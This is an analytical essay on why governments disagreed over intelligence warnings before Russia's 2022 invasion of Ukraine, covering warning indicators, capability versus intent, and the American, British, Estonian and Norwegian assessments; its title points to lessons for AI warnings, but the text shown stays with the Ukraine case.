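# Why governments disagreed about the warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and what follows for warnings about dangerous AI

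## The months before the invasion, and how intelligence agencies warn of war

Before dawn on 24 February 2022, Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, including an attack on Kyiv, eight years after it had annexed Crimea and begun backing separatists in the eastern Donbas region. The United States and Britain had warned of the invasion for months. France, Germany and Ukraine's own leaders received many of the same warnings but doubted them. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian build-up and journalists could watch it grow, but governments disagreed about what the troops were for. Judging the purpose of such a build-up is part of warning intelligence, which aims to tell decision-makers of a threat early enough for them to act.

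### From the first build-up to 24 February

The US military first raised the alarm on 31 March 2021, with an alert of a "potential imminent crisis" over Russian drills near the Ukrainian border, according to *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (Hinnant, Chernov and colleagues, 2022), an Associated Press reconstruction. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that Ukrainian sources put the force at up to 80,000 troops. Moscow soon ordered the soldiers back to their bases but had them leave their heavy weapons in Crimea and in the Voronezh region next to Ukraine, where any returning soldiers could use them. President Volodymyr Zelensky welcomed the withdrawal, and President Joe Biden agreed to meet Vladimir Putin in Geneva. Every government involved had now seen a large Russian build-up end without a war.

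In July Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. In September Russia held Zapad-21 with Belarus, Ukraine's northern neighbour. It was one of the large exercises that Russia rotates among its main military districts. Moscow suggested that as many as 200,000 troops took part, a figure that Gustafson and colleagues call grossly inflated. British officials paid more attention to what happened afterwards, when some of the best-known units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition.

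By October 2021 the White House was holding high-level meetings on intelligence that pointed to a major attack. About 90,000 Russian troops were near the border in early November, and Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell the Kremlin that the US could see the buildup. In December US officials told the *Washington Post* that the force could grow to 175,000, enough for an offensive early in 2022.

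Diplomacy continued that winter as Russia deployed its troops. On 15 December Putin demanded a ban on NATO membership for Ukraine and other former Soviet states, an end to NATO weapons deployments in those countries, and a withdrawal of NATO forces from Eastern Europe. A Russian deputy foreign minister said on 10 January that there were no plans to attack. Two days later the United States and NATO rejected the demands, and Russian troop movements sped up. By early February about 150,000 Russian troops were positioned around Ukraine, and President Emmanuel Macron of France flew to Moscow and then to Kyiv in a last attempt to prevent a war.

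Biden had told allies that Russia might attack on Wednesday 16 February. No attack came that day, and Ukraine held a "day of national unity". Russia's ambassador to the European Union joked that European wars rarely start on a Wednesday. On 17 February the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, publicly predicted that Russia would stage a provocation, hold a theatrical meeting of its leaders, proclaim that it was defending ethnic Russians, and then attack, with Kyiv as a main target. Putin did hold a televised meeting of his security officials, and he recognised the two separatist republics in the Donbas. The invasion began on 24 February.

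Governments' forecasts in those last weeks differed far more than their troop counts. American and British intelligence expected a full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv. Estonia's foreign intelligence service wrote that Russian forces would be ready for one from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm and that Putin had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. Ukrainian commanders expected the fighting to start in the Donbas, and Zelensky saw the build-up as psychological pressure.

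### Indicators

Intelligence agencies have watched for war in broadly the same way since the early Cold War. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who worked mostly on warning, described the method in a classified handbook in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is the shorter public version. The basic tool is the indicator, an observable step that is likely if an attack is coming and unlikely otherwise, such as moving blood supplies to a border. Analysts list indicators in advance, and collectors look out for them. American agencies began doing this around 1948. Britain adapted an American list of 112 indicators, the historian Michael Goodman said in November 2021 in *The Joint Intelligence Committee and Reading the Russian Mindset*.

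Some items on a list of warning signs follow from logic, since every army has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and order the attack. Others come from the opponent's military doctrine. Grabo most valued the record of what the same country had done before a real attack, and American analysts refined their lists for the Soviet bloc after it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

An analyst should give more weight to a sighting that would be rare without a war. In an example with invented figures, an analyst puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. Tanks gather near the border before nine in ten attacks and in eight in ten large bluffs, so seeing them multiplies the odds by 9/8 and raises the chance to about 22 per cent. Blood supplies move forward before six in ten attacks but in only one in twenty bluffs, so seeing this movement multiplies the odds by twelve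 and raises the chance from 20 to 75 per cent. This is why US officials gave so much weight to the movement of medical supplies, including blood, in February 2022. It wasn't proof, because a government could also move blood to make a bluff convincing. The more plausible that seems, the less the sighting should raise the odds.

Grabo warned against expecting much of the lists. Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the listed steps, and collectors see only a fraction of those. Ticking off items, she wrote, "has never produced warning, and it never will". She put more trust in a chronology that records each event under the day it happened, not the day it was reported. A chronology kept in 2021 would have shown the heavy weapons left behind in spring together with the units that stayed in Belarus after September.

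### Capability and intent

Capability here means what an actor can do with the forces it has in place, and intent means what it has decided or plans to do with them. An old military maxim holds that intelligence should judge only capability. Grabo traces it to the needs of a field commander, who has to prepare for whatever the enemy opposite him can do. Political leaders, however, want to know what will happen, and they blame an agency that fails to warn of an attack even if it counted the tanks correctly.

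Analysts can measure an army's capability, though less precisely than the maxim implies. Grabo found that they usually undercount an army on the move. In 1950, the Chinese force gathering in Manchuria was probably at least twice as large as most estimates. Supplies are harder to assess than troops, and morale and training are harder still. The published figures for late 2021 don't quite match. One account gives 90,000 troops near the border in early November, and the document that US officials showed to reporters gives 70,000 a month later. But the forces being assessed already exist, so better pictures or more time can correct these errors.

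Satellites cannot photograph a leader's intentions. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure*, David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, uses an old distinction between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody is hiding, so a good enough spy could in principle obtain it. A mystery concerns a fact that does not exist yet. If an autocrat has massed troops on a border but has not decided whether threats will be enough, no source can report his decision. Goodman gives three conditions that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, the body in which intelligence chiefs and senior officials agree on assessments, looked for before it concluded that one country would attack another: the political will to act, a political end that force would achieve, and military preparations already under way, the only one of the three that satellites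 can help to establish.

Analysts therefore infer intent, and much of their evidence is capability. In *Introducing the Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique*, an article in the CIA's journal, Batchelder (2022) distinguishes static capability, such as an armoured brigade in its garrison, from dynamic capability, such as the same brigade moving toward a border. Grabo went further, arguing that states do not ordinarily pay for a huge build-up without expecting to use it, so the build-up is often the best single sign of intent. She asked readers to imagine how unreasonable it would have been for German generals in the spring of 1944 to see the Allied armies in England and conclude that nobody could judge their purpose.

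Spring 2021 is an awkward case for Grabo's rule, because anyone who applied it strictly that April would have forecast an invasion, and the soldiers left instead. As Grabo herself said, the rule gives a probability, so one exception doesn't refute it, but this exception was recent and involved the same army on the same border. The second build-up differed in its details. Units didn't go home, and Russia brought in ammunition, the support troops that an invasion needs and, late in the build-up, blood supplies.

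### Why the date is the weakest part of a warning

Grabo found that evidence of a coming attack often gets worse as the hour approaches, though most people assume the opposite. Satellites and agents can see whole divisions and their supplies move, but those movements may finish weeks ahead. After that, only staff meetings, the issue of ammunition and the order itself remain, and with troops in position the order need go out "no more than a few hours ahead". Douglas Nicoll, a veteran British intelligence officer whom the government asked in 1980 to study how well it had foreseen foreign attacks, came to much the same view. He wrote that planning and training may take up to a year, while the final readying and deployment may be quite short.

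Planned attack dates also slip. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a fixed starting day, of which 44 per cent began late and 5 per cent early. Hitler is said to have put off his attack in the west 29 times. A German officer passed nearly all the dates to the Dutch, who had stopped listening by May 1940, when he gave them a week's notice of the real one. Grabo advised analysts to concentrate on whether the adversary is preparing to attack at all, which they have a good chance of getting right, and to offer a range of dates if pressed. In 2022 officials named 20 January, then 16 February, then some day before the Winter Olympics closed on 20 February. All were wrong, the last by four days. Until January the US position was that Putin had not yet decided to invade. Less than a week before the attack, Biden said for the first time that he was convinced Putin had decided.

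### Reaching a decision-maker

"Warning that exists only in the mind of the analyst is useless", Grabo wrote. A policymaker must receive the warning and know that he has been warned. Gentry and Gordon (2019), in *Strategic warning intelligence*, likewise define strategic warning as alerting senior leaders to threats and opportunities that require action. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, treats explicit communication intended to produce an effect as part of warning.

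Grabo's example is Korea in 1950. American troops met Chinese soldiers there in late October, and by 15 November the responsible committee in Washington had issued a substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Nobody can now say who read or believed it. No order went out to halt the advance toward the Chinese border, and the Chinese attacked on 26 November.

It is less clear what makes leaders listen to warnings. According to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, Erik Dahl's book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares failures with successes and finds that success depends on precise, tactical-level intelligence and on decision-makers who are willing to act on it. Grabo distrusted waiting for precision. In August 1968, US agencies had excellent evidence that the Soviet Union could invade Czechoslovakia but put off judging whether it would, apparently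 hoping for more specific evidence, which did not come in time. The two views are partly compatible, since Dahl describes what tends to stop attacks and Grabo describes what analysts can count on having. The intelligence before the 2022 invasion was unusually precise. Gustafson and colleagues credit that precision with persuading ministers in London and Washington, but Paris, Berlin and Kyiv saw much of the same detail and remained doubtful.

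Intelligence agencies also have to decide how sure to be before they warn. Gustafson and colleagues write that if the threshold for a warning is too low, leaders learn to ignore warnings, and if it is too high, the warning arrives when nothing useful remains to do. The trust a warner loses when a predicted event does not happen on time is called the false alarm cost. For at least a year before June 1950, American agencies received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a given date, and they gave the one for June no more credit than the others. In the autumn of 1969, US analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks running, then dropped the forecast because their readers had begun to question it, though the analysts still believed it. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

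A high threshold for warning of war is attractive because a forecast of peace is nearly always right. Goodman's essay on the British committee, *The Joint Intelligence Committee* (Engelsberg Ideas), ends with a Foreign Office analyst who denied every year that war was coming and said he had been wrong only twice, in 1914 and 1939.

### Two ways to explain a build-up away

Nicoll examined seven cases and listed six traps for analysts. The best known is mirror-imaging, the assumption that another actor weighs costs, risks and facts as you would. In 1968, the Joint Intelligence Committee thought a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia unlikely because the world would react so badly, a consideration that mattered more in London than in Moscow. A later study by the Ministry of Defence concluded that the military evidence, taken alone, would have suggested something more than an exercise. The political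 judgement had led the committee to give that evidence less weight. Another trap is perseveration, the tendency to keep a first assessment despite evidence against it.

The other explanation is coercive diplomacy, which means threatening force to win concessions without intending to use it. The committee saw the exercises around Czechoslovakia that summer as coercive diplomacy, a war of nerves to make the Czechoslovak leader, Alexander Dubček, give in.

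This reading has some basis, since governments do bluff, and a bluff has to look like the real thing. It is hard to test because, as Grabo describes, a state may prepare an attack in earnest while hoping that the threat alone will bring the other side to terms. Its troops then behave as they would in a bluff, and the date of any attack depends on when its leaders give up on talks. Russia's demands of 15 December, backed by an army, and the weeks of talks that followed were consistent with both a bluff and this kind of preparation.

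## The United States: right about the attack, wrong about how the war would go

American officials took about six months to go from suspecting a Russian attack to being convinced of one. In April 2021 they judged the Russian build-up to be an exercise or, at worst, the prelude to a small incursion. By mid-October the president's advisers were showing him a Russian plan to take Kyiv. *Out of the Shadows*, a monograph by Jones (2026) for the US Army War College, traces the change through press reports and officials' later recollections. The officials were right about the attack, but they were badly wrong when they told the president and Congress that Russia would win quickly.

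### From an exercise to a war plan

Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, believed that Putin was considering some kind of military action and did not think Russia had moved its troops in April for diplomatic effect. The size of the force suggested that any action would be limited. The White House responded with the June summit in Geneva. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that one motive was to give Russia a way to de-escalate around Ukraine. After the meeting, the White House thought it had defused the crisis.

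According to The Intercept (2022), though, US intelligence had noticed that the spring withdrawal was only partial. When Putin published his July essay, US officials took it as a sign that his thinking had changed. In September analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, compared Zapad-21 with the previous year's exercise and found that it was larger and had a different mix of forces. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the agency's director, called this a "pretty significant tell". The mix of forces probably mattered more than the size, which would have been weak evidence on its own because Moscow was exaggerating its numbers. The analysts took a preliminary assessment to General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who asked for more detail and then wanted the other agencies to discuss it.

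By October, General Paul Nakasone, director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was convinced that Russia would invade. Around the middle of the month, Biden's advisers briefed him in the Oval Office. Using intercepts, human sources and satellite imagery, they could now describe Russia's plan. Two forces would come from the north and take Kyiv within a few days. Russian military intelligence would eliminate Zelensky and install a friendly government. A third force would advance west to the Dnieper river while a fourth came out of Crimea to take the south-east. After a pause to rearm, the Russians would push on to a line running from Belarus to Moldova, leaving a small Ukrainian state to the west. Milley expected the attack in winter, when frozen ground would bear the weight of tanks.

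Besides keeping units in place and stockpiling supplies, Russia was funding reserve forces and making budget decisions that also suggested it would attack. Such spending is useful evidence because few outsiders can see it, and a state that is bluffing gains little by paying for preparations that its opponent will probably never notice.

None of this proved that Putin would give the order. General staffs write plans for wars that never happen, and some people in the administration still saw the build-up as intimidation. Without waiting for them to agree, the White House set up a "tiger team" of experts from several agencies, who wrote playbooks for the first two weeks of a crisis. The playbooks covered a show of force, a limited incursion, all-out war and an occupation of most of Ukraine. This kind of planning takes few resources, so officials could justify it well before they were sure.

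The force of 175,000 projected in December amounted to as many as 100 battalion tactical groups (mixed formations of infantry, armour and artillery). Only 50 were in place, so half of the force was still a prediction. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, north-west of Kyiv, and bring in airborne troops to capture the city faster. Russian troops landed there on the first day of the invasion. In late January the administration disclosed that Russia was building field hospitals and stocking blood. US intelligence also showed new roads and temporary structures near the border.

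### Explaining a war that looked self-defeating

American officials, like their sceptical allies, thought an invasion would be a disaster for Russia. Sullivan later said that the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to an attack, and just as overwhelmingly to its being "a crazy thing to do". Mirror-imaging could have led them to doubt that the attack was coming. In *What I Learned about how the U.S. Handled the Run-Up*, a commentary on the oral history that Politico published in February 2023, Drezner thinks the Americans avoided this because they stopped assuming that Putin shared their preferences.

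US officials tried to see the choice as Putin saw it. He had written that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he could see Ukraine moving towards the West and NATO. Haines argued that for someone who felt he had to stop this whatever the consequences, the task would only get harder with time. Burns, who had dealt with Putin for years, thought he was fixated on controlling Ukraine and was persuading himself that he was running out of time to do it. Putin was therefore comparing war with losing Ukraine for good, whereas a Western official would have compared it with a tolerable peace.

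The situation in Europe also made the timing look favourable to Putin. According to Jones, he expected domestic troubles to keep the main European powers from uniting. Merkel was leaving office in Germany, Macron was facing re-election against a strengthening right, and Britain was struggling with Brexit and high energy prices. Europe also relied on Russian oil and gas, and Russia had built up financial reserves that would help it withstand sanctions. Anyone who believed all this, and also expected the Russian army to win quickly, could see a war that winter as a reasonable risk.

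Reconstructions of this kind deserve some suspicion. A clever analyst can find beliefs that would make almost any action look sensible, and most of these explanations come from interviews given after the invasion, when everyone knew what Putin had done. Drezner notes that such recollections tend to be self-serving. But the officials predicted the attack from the plan and the troop movements, and reconstructing Putin's beliefs only removed a reason to doubt that evidence. The account of his thinking could not have predicted the attack alone, because it would have fitted April 2021 nearly as well, when the soldiers went home.

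### Burns in Moscow, and the order that nobody had seen

Burns went to Moscow that November to warn Russia about the consequences of an invasion. He and the US ambassador, John Sullivan, met Nikolai Patrushev, a hawkish adviser to Putin. Patrushev said nothing about the invasion, according to Massicot (2023), but Burns inferred from his manner that Russia's military could achieve what it wanted. Burns also spoke to Putin, but only by phone from the Kremlin, because Putin was at his residence in Sochi, isolating himself from COVID-19. The White House hoped the trip would deter Putin, or at least reveal something of his motives, but it didn't deter him.

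Burns's conclusion was a little at odds with the administration's public line. Jones writes that Burns left Moscow believing that Putin had already decided to invade, and Massicot writes that Burns and the ambassador told Biden that Moscow had made up its mind. Yet on 3 November, around the time of the trip, Milley said publicly that an invasion was not imminent, and for more than three months afterwards the administration was careful to say that it knew of no final decision.

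The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Burns had judged Putin's state of mind from a phone call and a conversation with an adviser. A final decision meant an order to invade, and in November there was probably no such order yet. Even on 11 February, when Jake Sullivan told Americans to leave Ukraine because an invasion could come "any day now", US intelligence indicated that Putin and a few advisers were still working out when the troops would be ready and when to send them in. The administration also left room for diplomacy by saying that the decision was open, and it was still pursuing talks, including a two-hour video call between Biden and Putin on 7 December.

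By then the agencies were trying to work out which day Russia would attack. On 10 February they told the White House to expect an attack around 16 or 17 February. Derek Chollet, a senior State Department official, said the government had had strategic warning for months but was only now getting tactical warning of when an attack might start. Analysts were puzzled that Moscow had not passed its war plans to its field commanders, and that soldiers arriving at forward positions did not know they were probably about to fight. A doubter could have taken this as a sign of a bluff. On 16 February, after Russia said it was pulling units back, American officials told reporters that it had added perhaps 7,000 troops. On 18 February, Biden stopped saying that Putin had yet to decide.

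### The forecast of a quick Russian victory

Officials were nearly as confident about the outcome of the war. Jones reports that Milley and his colleagues had no doubt that Ukrainians would fight hard, but had questions about Zelensky's leadership and thought Kyiv would fall because of Russia's advantage in troops and weapons. *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) recalls that Milley reportedly told members of Congress this could happen within 72 hours of an attack. The estimates reported from those briefings in early February were that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers would be killed. Officials also thought the fighting could kill or wound as many as 50,000 civilians.

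The CIA was just as pessimistic. Its officials told Biden that the best he could hope for was a guerrilla war by the remnants of a beaten Ukrainian army, according to current and former officials quoted in The Intercept's *The CIA Thought Putin Would Quickly Conquer Ukraine*. The agency was already planning covert support for such an insurgency when the invasion began. The government pulled some of its secret personnel out of Ukraine and sent them back when Kyiv held, though one official insisted that the withdrawal was only partial.

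Russian columns failed to take the capital, and by August 2022 the Pentagon estimated that Russia had lost 70,000 to 80,000 soldiers killed or wounded. That figure covers six months and includes the wounded, so it can't be compared directly with the 4,000 deaths in the February estimate. But the February estimate was for a short war that Russia would win, which is not how the war went.

Washington judged Russia's intent better than its capability, although intent is normally harder to judge. It had good images of the Russian army, and its error was not in counting Russian forces.

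### What the equipment counts left out

The historian Hew Strachan lists eight faulty assumptions behind the pre-war forecasts in his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study of the failure, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2024). One is that analysts began from the *Military Balance*, an annual survey of every country's troops and equipment. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But Russia gathered at most about 175,000 troops for the invasion, fewer than Ukraine had in its active army, and they had to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Spread evenly, that is 175 soldiers per kilometre, including drivers and mechanics. An attacker concentrates its troops, so the average understates what Russia could do at any one point, but it suggests how few would be left to hold a country of Ukraine's size.

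The terrain also made the plan harder to carry out. The Pripet marshes lie north of Kyiv, and both sides in the two world wars avoided them as unsuitable for large operations. Milley's October briefing had assumed frozen ground, but in late February it was not frozen. Russian columns that could not cross open country had to use the roads, and Ukraine could fortify the towns where the roads met.

The hardest things to measure were inside the two armies. Berrier admitted to a Senate hearing in March 2022 that he had made "a bad assessment". He had thought the Ukrainians less ready than they should be and had therefore questioned their will to fight. He added that morale and will are very difficult to judge. In the summer of 2021, US intelligence had greatly underestimated how fast the American-backed government in Afghanistan would collapse, and a few months later it underestimated the Ukrainian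 army. These opposite errors support his point, because a steady bias for or against US partners would have produced the same kind of mistake both times.

Some of the neglect was avoidable. American and NATO intelligence studied Russia because Russia was the enemy, and paid little attention to Ukraine. Yet British, Canadian and American officers had been training Ukrainian troops for years. In Britain, at least, the trainers' reports went into a separate file on defence relations, and nobody used them to judge how Ukraine would fight.

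The former officials who spoke to The Intercept said corruption had hollowed out the Russian army and its suppliers, and that US agencies missed this because they relied too much on satellites and intercepts. More spies might have helped, though the agencies did have human sources, who had helped them learn of the war plan. A current official said instead that Putin had imposed an impossible plan and that the army prepared badly because of it. This fits the February reports of field commanders who had not been told what they were going to do. Analysts had puzzled over what those reports meant for whether Russia would attack. The reports were also evidence that it would fight badly, but it is not clear that anyone in Washington used them that way.

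Strachan also thinks that the Americans avoided mirror-imaging when they judged Putin's motives but not when they judged his army. They expected Russia to open with an overwhelming air campaign, as the United States had done in Iraq in 2003, and then to win a quick conventional victory followed by an insurgency, which is roughly how their own wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had gone. Access to the Russian plan may have made this worse, since the plan had Kyiv falling within days and American advisers expected the same. A source close to an enemy's planners can reveal what they intend, but the intelligence will also include any mistakes they have made about their own army.

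### Who was to blame, and did it matter?

In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Cohen and O'Brien argue that the expert community grossly overestimated Russia and dismissed Ukraine's chances, and they find the experts' certainty as remarkable as the error. More seriously, they write that for years analysts argued publicly against giving Ukraine crucial military aid, on the grounds that Russia would win before the aid could make a difference. After the invasion, some of Ukraine's friends hesitated to send advanced weapons, partly because they thought the country would be overrun before it could use them.

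Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian armed forces, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), which blames politicians and pundits more than specialists. As late as January 2014, a NATO college held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" Then Russia took Crimea, and Western opinion swung from dismissing its army to fearing it. Specialists warned against the swing at the time. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll wrote that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. Renz adds that everyone in the field has known since the 1960s that counting equipment reveals little about fighting power. Analysts still count it because morale, leadership and corruption change over time and matter differently in each war, and no one has found a reliable way to combine them. Worst-case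 estimates also suit people arguing for bigger defence budgets.

The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) likewise replies to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. This is true, but it explains why the forecast was wrong better than it excuses how officials presented it. If nobody can measure an army's will to fight, officials who tell Congress that a capital may fall in 72 hours should also say how wide the range of other outcomes is. Renz argues persuasively that the specialists were more careful than their critics allow, and she says that a quick Russian victory was far from a consensus view among them. But the heads of US intelligence agencies have admitted their mistakes, and the forecast that reached the president seems to have included little of the specialists' caution.

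The error may have slowed the supply of weapons. Senator Angus King implied that Washington would have sent more arms, and sooner, if it had understood the situation better, but Renz calls this difficult to verify in hindsight. Biden's determination to avoid a direct war with Russia was another reason for restraint, and it shaped each step his administration took. In late August 2021, before anyone had briefed him on a plan to take Kyiv, the administration sent Ukraine mainly defensive weapons from American stocks. His fear of escalation would have remained even if his advisers had expected Ukraine to hold. But pessimism about Ukraine's chances gave even officials who were not worried about escalation a reason to send less, and Cohen and O'Brien can point to people who made that argument in public before the war.

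## Britain, Estonia and Norway: allies who took the threat seriously

Of the European allies, Britain came closest to the American view of Putin's plans, largely because it was reading the same intelligence. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, along with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The BBC's *Ukraine*, which is based on interviews with British and American officials, quotes one person involved calling the work on Russia a "family" operation. One Western official said that from the summer of 2021 they watched a small group of senior Russians plan an invasion of the whole country.

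### How London was persuaded

British agencies collected some of this intelligence themselves. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, lists their contributions in its *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023). Intelligence from GCHQ was "fundamental" to the British assessment of the risk of war. The Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, which runs agents abroad, helped show what Russia intended. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, gave ministers and allies advance warning. The agencies gave the committee these details in lists of their own achievements, so they are good evidence of who worked on the question but weaker evidence of how much each agency mattered. The sources remain secret.

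Some people in London could hardly believe the agencies' reports. The BBC found that many, inside government and out, couldn't imagine a major land war in twenty-first-century Europe. Anyone who saw the new build-up as sabre-rattling could also point to April 2021, when Russia had massed troops and then withdrawn them.

The April precedent became less convincing to British officials after September, when some of the Zapad-21 units stayed in Belarus with their ammunition, and even less convincing when support units followed. Doubters could still call this a more elaborate bluff, but they could no longer argue that it resembled the April buildup.

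Most of the remaining doubt in London ended late in 2021, when the Joint Intelligence Committee formally judged an invasion "highly likely". The assessment process was strict because in 2003 the government had improvised a public case for war in Iraq using intelligence, much of which was wrong. Procedures introduced afterwards required formal assessment of secret material before ministers could use it in public. The British judgement came some weeks after Biden's advisers had shown him the Russian plan in mid-October, but the committee had tested the evidence first. The officials who describe the process this way were speaking after the invasion had proved them right, and they may remember it as more orderly than it was.

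### What "highly likely" meant

The committee's phrase, "highly likely", means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale of seven probability terms, each tied to a range of percentages. *Blinded by Bias*, a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), gives three examples: a "remote chance" is 0 to 5 per cent, a "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50 per cent, and "almost certain" is 95 to 100 per cent. The committee was therefore telling ministers to expect an invasion while leaving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that none would come.

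Without a scale, readers supply their own numbers. A minister could easily take "a realistic possibility" to mean an outside chance, when analysts mean nearly even odds. Fixed terms also make it easier to see when an assessment has changed, and they let an agency check its record. If its judgements are sound, eight or nine in ten of the events it calls highly likely should happen. That check needs many judgements, so the 2022 invasion can't show whether 80 to 90 per cent was the right figure. A forecast of 60 per cent would also have been consistent with the invasion.

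The scale does not show how good the evidence is, and an estimate of 85 per cent could rest on one excellent source or twenty ordinary ones. The scale also does not define the event. "An invasion" might mean an advance in the Donbas or an assault on Kyiv, so the wording of a forecast matters as much as the number. The date needs a separate judgement. For nearly a dozen nights in February, a small group of intelligence officers went to bed early because they expected the attack to begin in the early hours but did not know which night.

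### What Britain did with the judgement

On 22 January 2022 the foreign secretary, Liz Truss, accused Russia of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Ukraine. According to the UK government's *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed*, the Russians were considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian MP, for the post. The statement also said Russian intelligence kept up links with several former politicians it named, including Serhiy Arbuzov, who was briefly acting prime minister in 2014. DW reported that the Foreign Office declined to provide evidence.

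This was a prebuttal, which means publishing intelligence about an opponent's plan before he carries it out. The claim matched the plan Biden had heard about in October, which included installing a friendly government in Kyiv. Russia never took Kyiv, so nobody can tell from events whether it would have installed Murayev. Truss's statement also described Russia as still considering whether to invade, which was Washington's public position.

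The Ministry of Defence took a greater risk when it posted the routes that Russian forces were likely to follow, using information from Defence Intelligence, because any error would have become public within days. Gustafson and colleagues report that the routes proved correct. Shortly before the invasion, Lieutenant General Jim Hockenhull, the head of Defence Intelligence, also publicly contradicted Russia's claim that it was withdrawing troops, saying that it was still adding to its forces.

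Britain sent weapons as well. Gustafson and colleagues write that the intelligence strengthened the case of those in London who already wanted to give Ukraine NLAWs, light anti-tank missiles that one soldier can carry and fire. The Intelligence and Security Committee records that the work of Defence Intelligence informed decisions on lethal aid. Few NATO governments sent arms before the war. British officials, like the Americans, expected Russia to win within weeks, but they sent the missiles anyway, so pessimism about Ukraine's chances did not have to mean withholding weapons. Light missiles were perhaps the easiest weapons for a pessimist to approve, since small groups of soldiers could keep using them after a larger defence had collapsed.

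### Estonia: ready for a large war, expecting a smaller one

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service published its annual report on 15 February, nine days before the invasion. Its chapter on Ukraine, *Russia is ready for war* (2022), described a force of 150,000 men drawn from every Russian military district and all twelve of Russia's armies. More than 60 tank and motor rifle battalions had moved to the border, with about ten battalions of Iskander ballistic missiles and full logistic support. About 20,000 more troops had gone to Belarus under cover of a joint exercise. According to the chapter, Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision is required".

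That sentence was right about Russia's capability, but it left open whether Putin would decide to invade. When Estonian television asked the service's director general, Mikk Marran, whether war was likely, he would not give odds. ERR News' *Marran* reports him saying that it was difficult to tell without access to Putin's head, and that the decision might come that evening, in two weeks or in a month. He warned that the crisis could last for months because Russia could rotate its units. On the day Russia's defence ministry announced withdrawals, he quoted a Ukrainian saying about believing what you see and not what you hear, and said he saw no sign of units leaving the border.

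Marran was more definite about the kind of attack to expect. Sytas (2022), reporting for Reuters, quotes him as saying that the Russians would probably bombard Ukraine with missiles and seize "key terrain", but would avoid large cities because holding them takes so many troops. He called an escalation in the Donbas "highly likely", since Russia could deny responsibility and perhaps escape sanctions.

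Russia instead attacked Kyiv on the first day. Marran's point about troops was sound, and the problem he identified was one of the reasons the Russian plan failed, but he wrongly assumed that Putin could see it too. The Americans, who had seen the plan, knew that Putin wanted Kyiv but mistakenly believed that he could take it. A year later, in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Foreword* (2023), Marran's successor recalled the warning that Russia would be able to launch a large-scale offensive in the second half of February, and wrote that "unfortunately, that is what happened". This describes the published report accurately but leaves out the smaller attack that Marran had told reporters to expect.

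### Norway and the other Baltic governments

The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2022* (2022), which closed for editing on 27 January, found "a real risk of Russia once again invading Ukraine". The service judged that Russia's larger military presence near Ukraine gave Moscow much more freedom to act. In the foreword, the service's director, Vice Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes, wrote that the outcome of the crisis was unknown. He went further when he presented the report on 11 February, saying, according to the Daily Sabah, that the Russians had everything they needed for any operation from a minor incursion in the east to a complete invasion, and that the choice was Putin's.

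A reader could take "real risk" to mean 15 per cent or 60. Other Norwegians put the risk quite low. General Eirik Kristoffersen, the chief of defence, questioned what Russia would gain from an invasion that could lose it its biggest gas customers, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Russia's threats bound to persist*. Many Norwegian defence experts also thought Putin would be deterred by what Russia stood to lose. In January the defence minister, Odd-Roger Enoksen, had wanted NATO to go on calling Russia a strategic partner. By 15 February he was standing beside the foreign minister, Anniken Huitfeldt, as she warned that an invasion could come at any time. Norway sent about 60 more soldiers to Lithuania but offered no military support to Ukraine.

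Latvia and Lithuania spoke earlier and more bluntly. On 24 January the Lithuanian foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, said his country was convinced a real war was likely. Two days later President Egils Levits of Latvia said Russia had significantly increased the threat of invasion in recent weeks. Both men also wanted their allies to act. Landsbergis was calling for "unbearable" sanctions on Russia, and Levits set out demands on NATO in the same statement.

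### How much the agreement proves

A government weighing these warnings in February 2022 had at least five allies that took the threat seriously: the United States, Britain and the three Baltic states. Their agreement should have carried more weight if they had reached their views separately.

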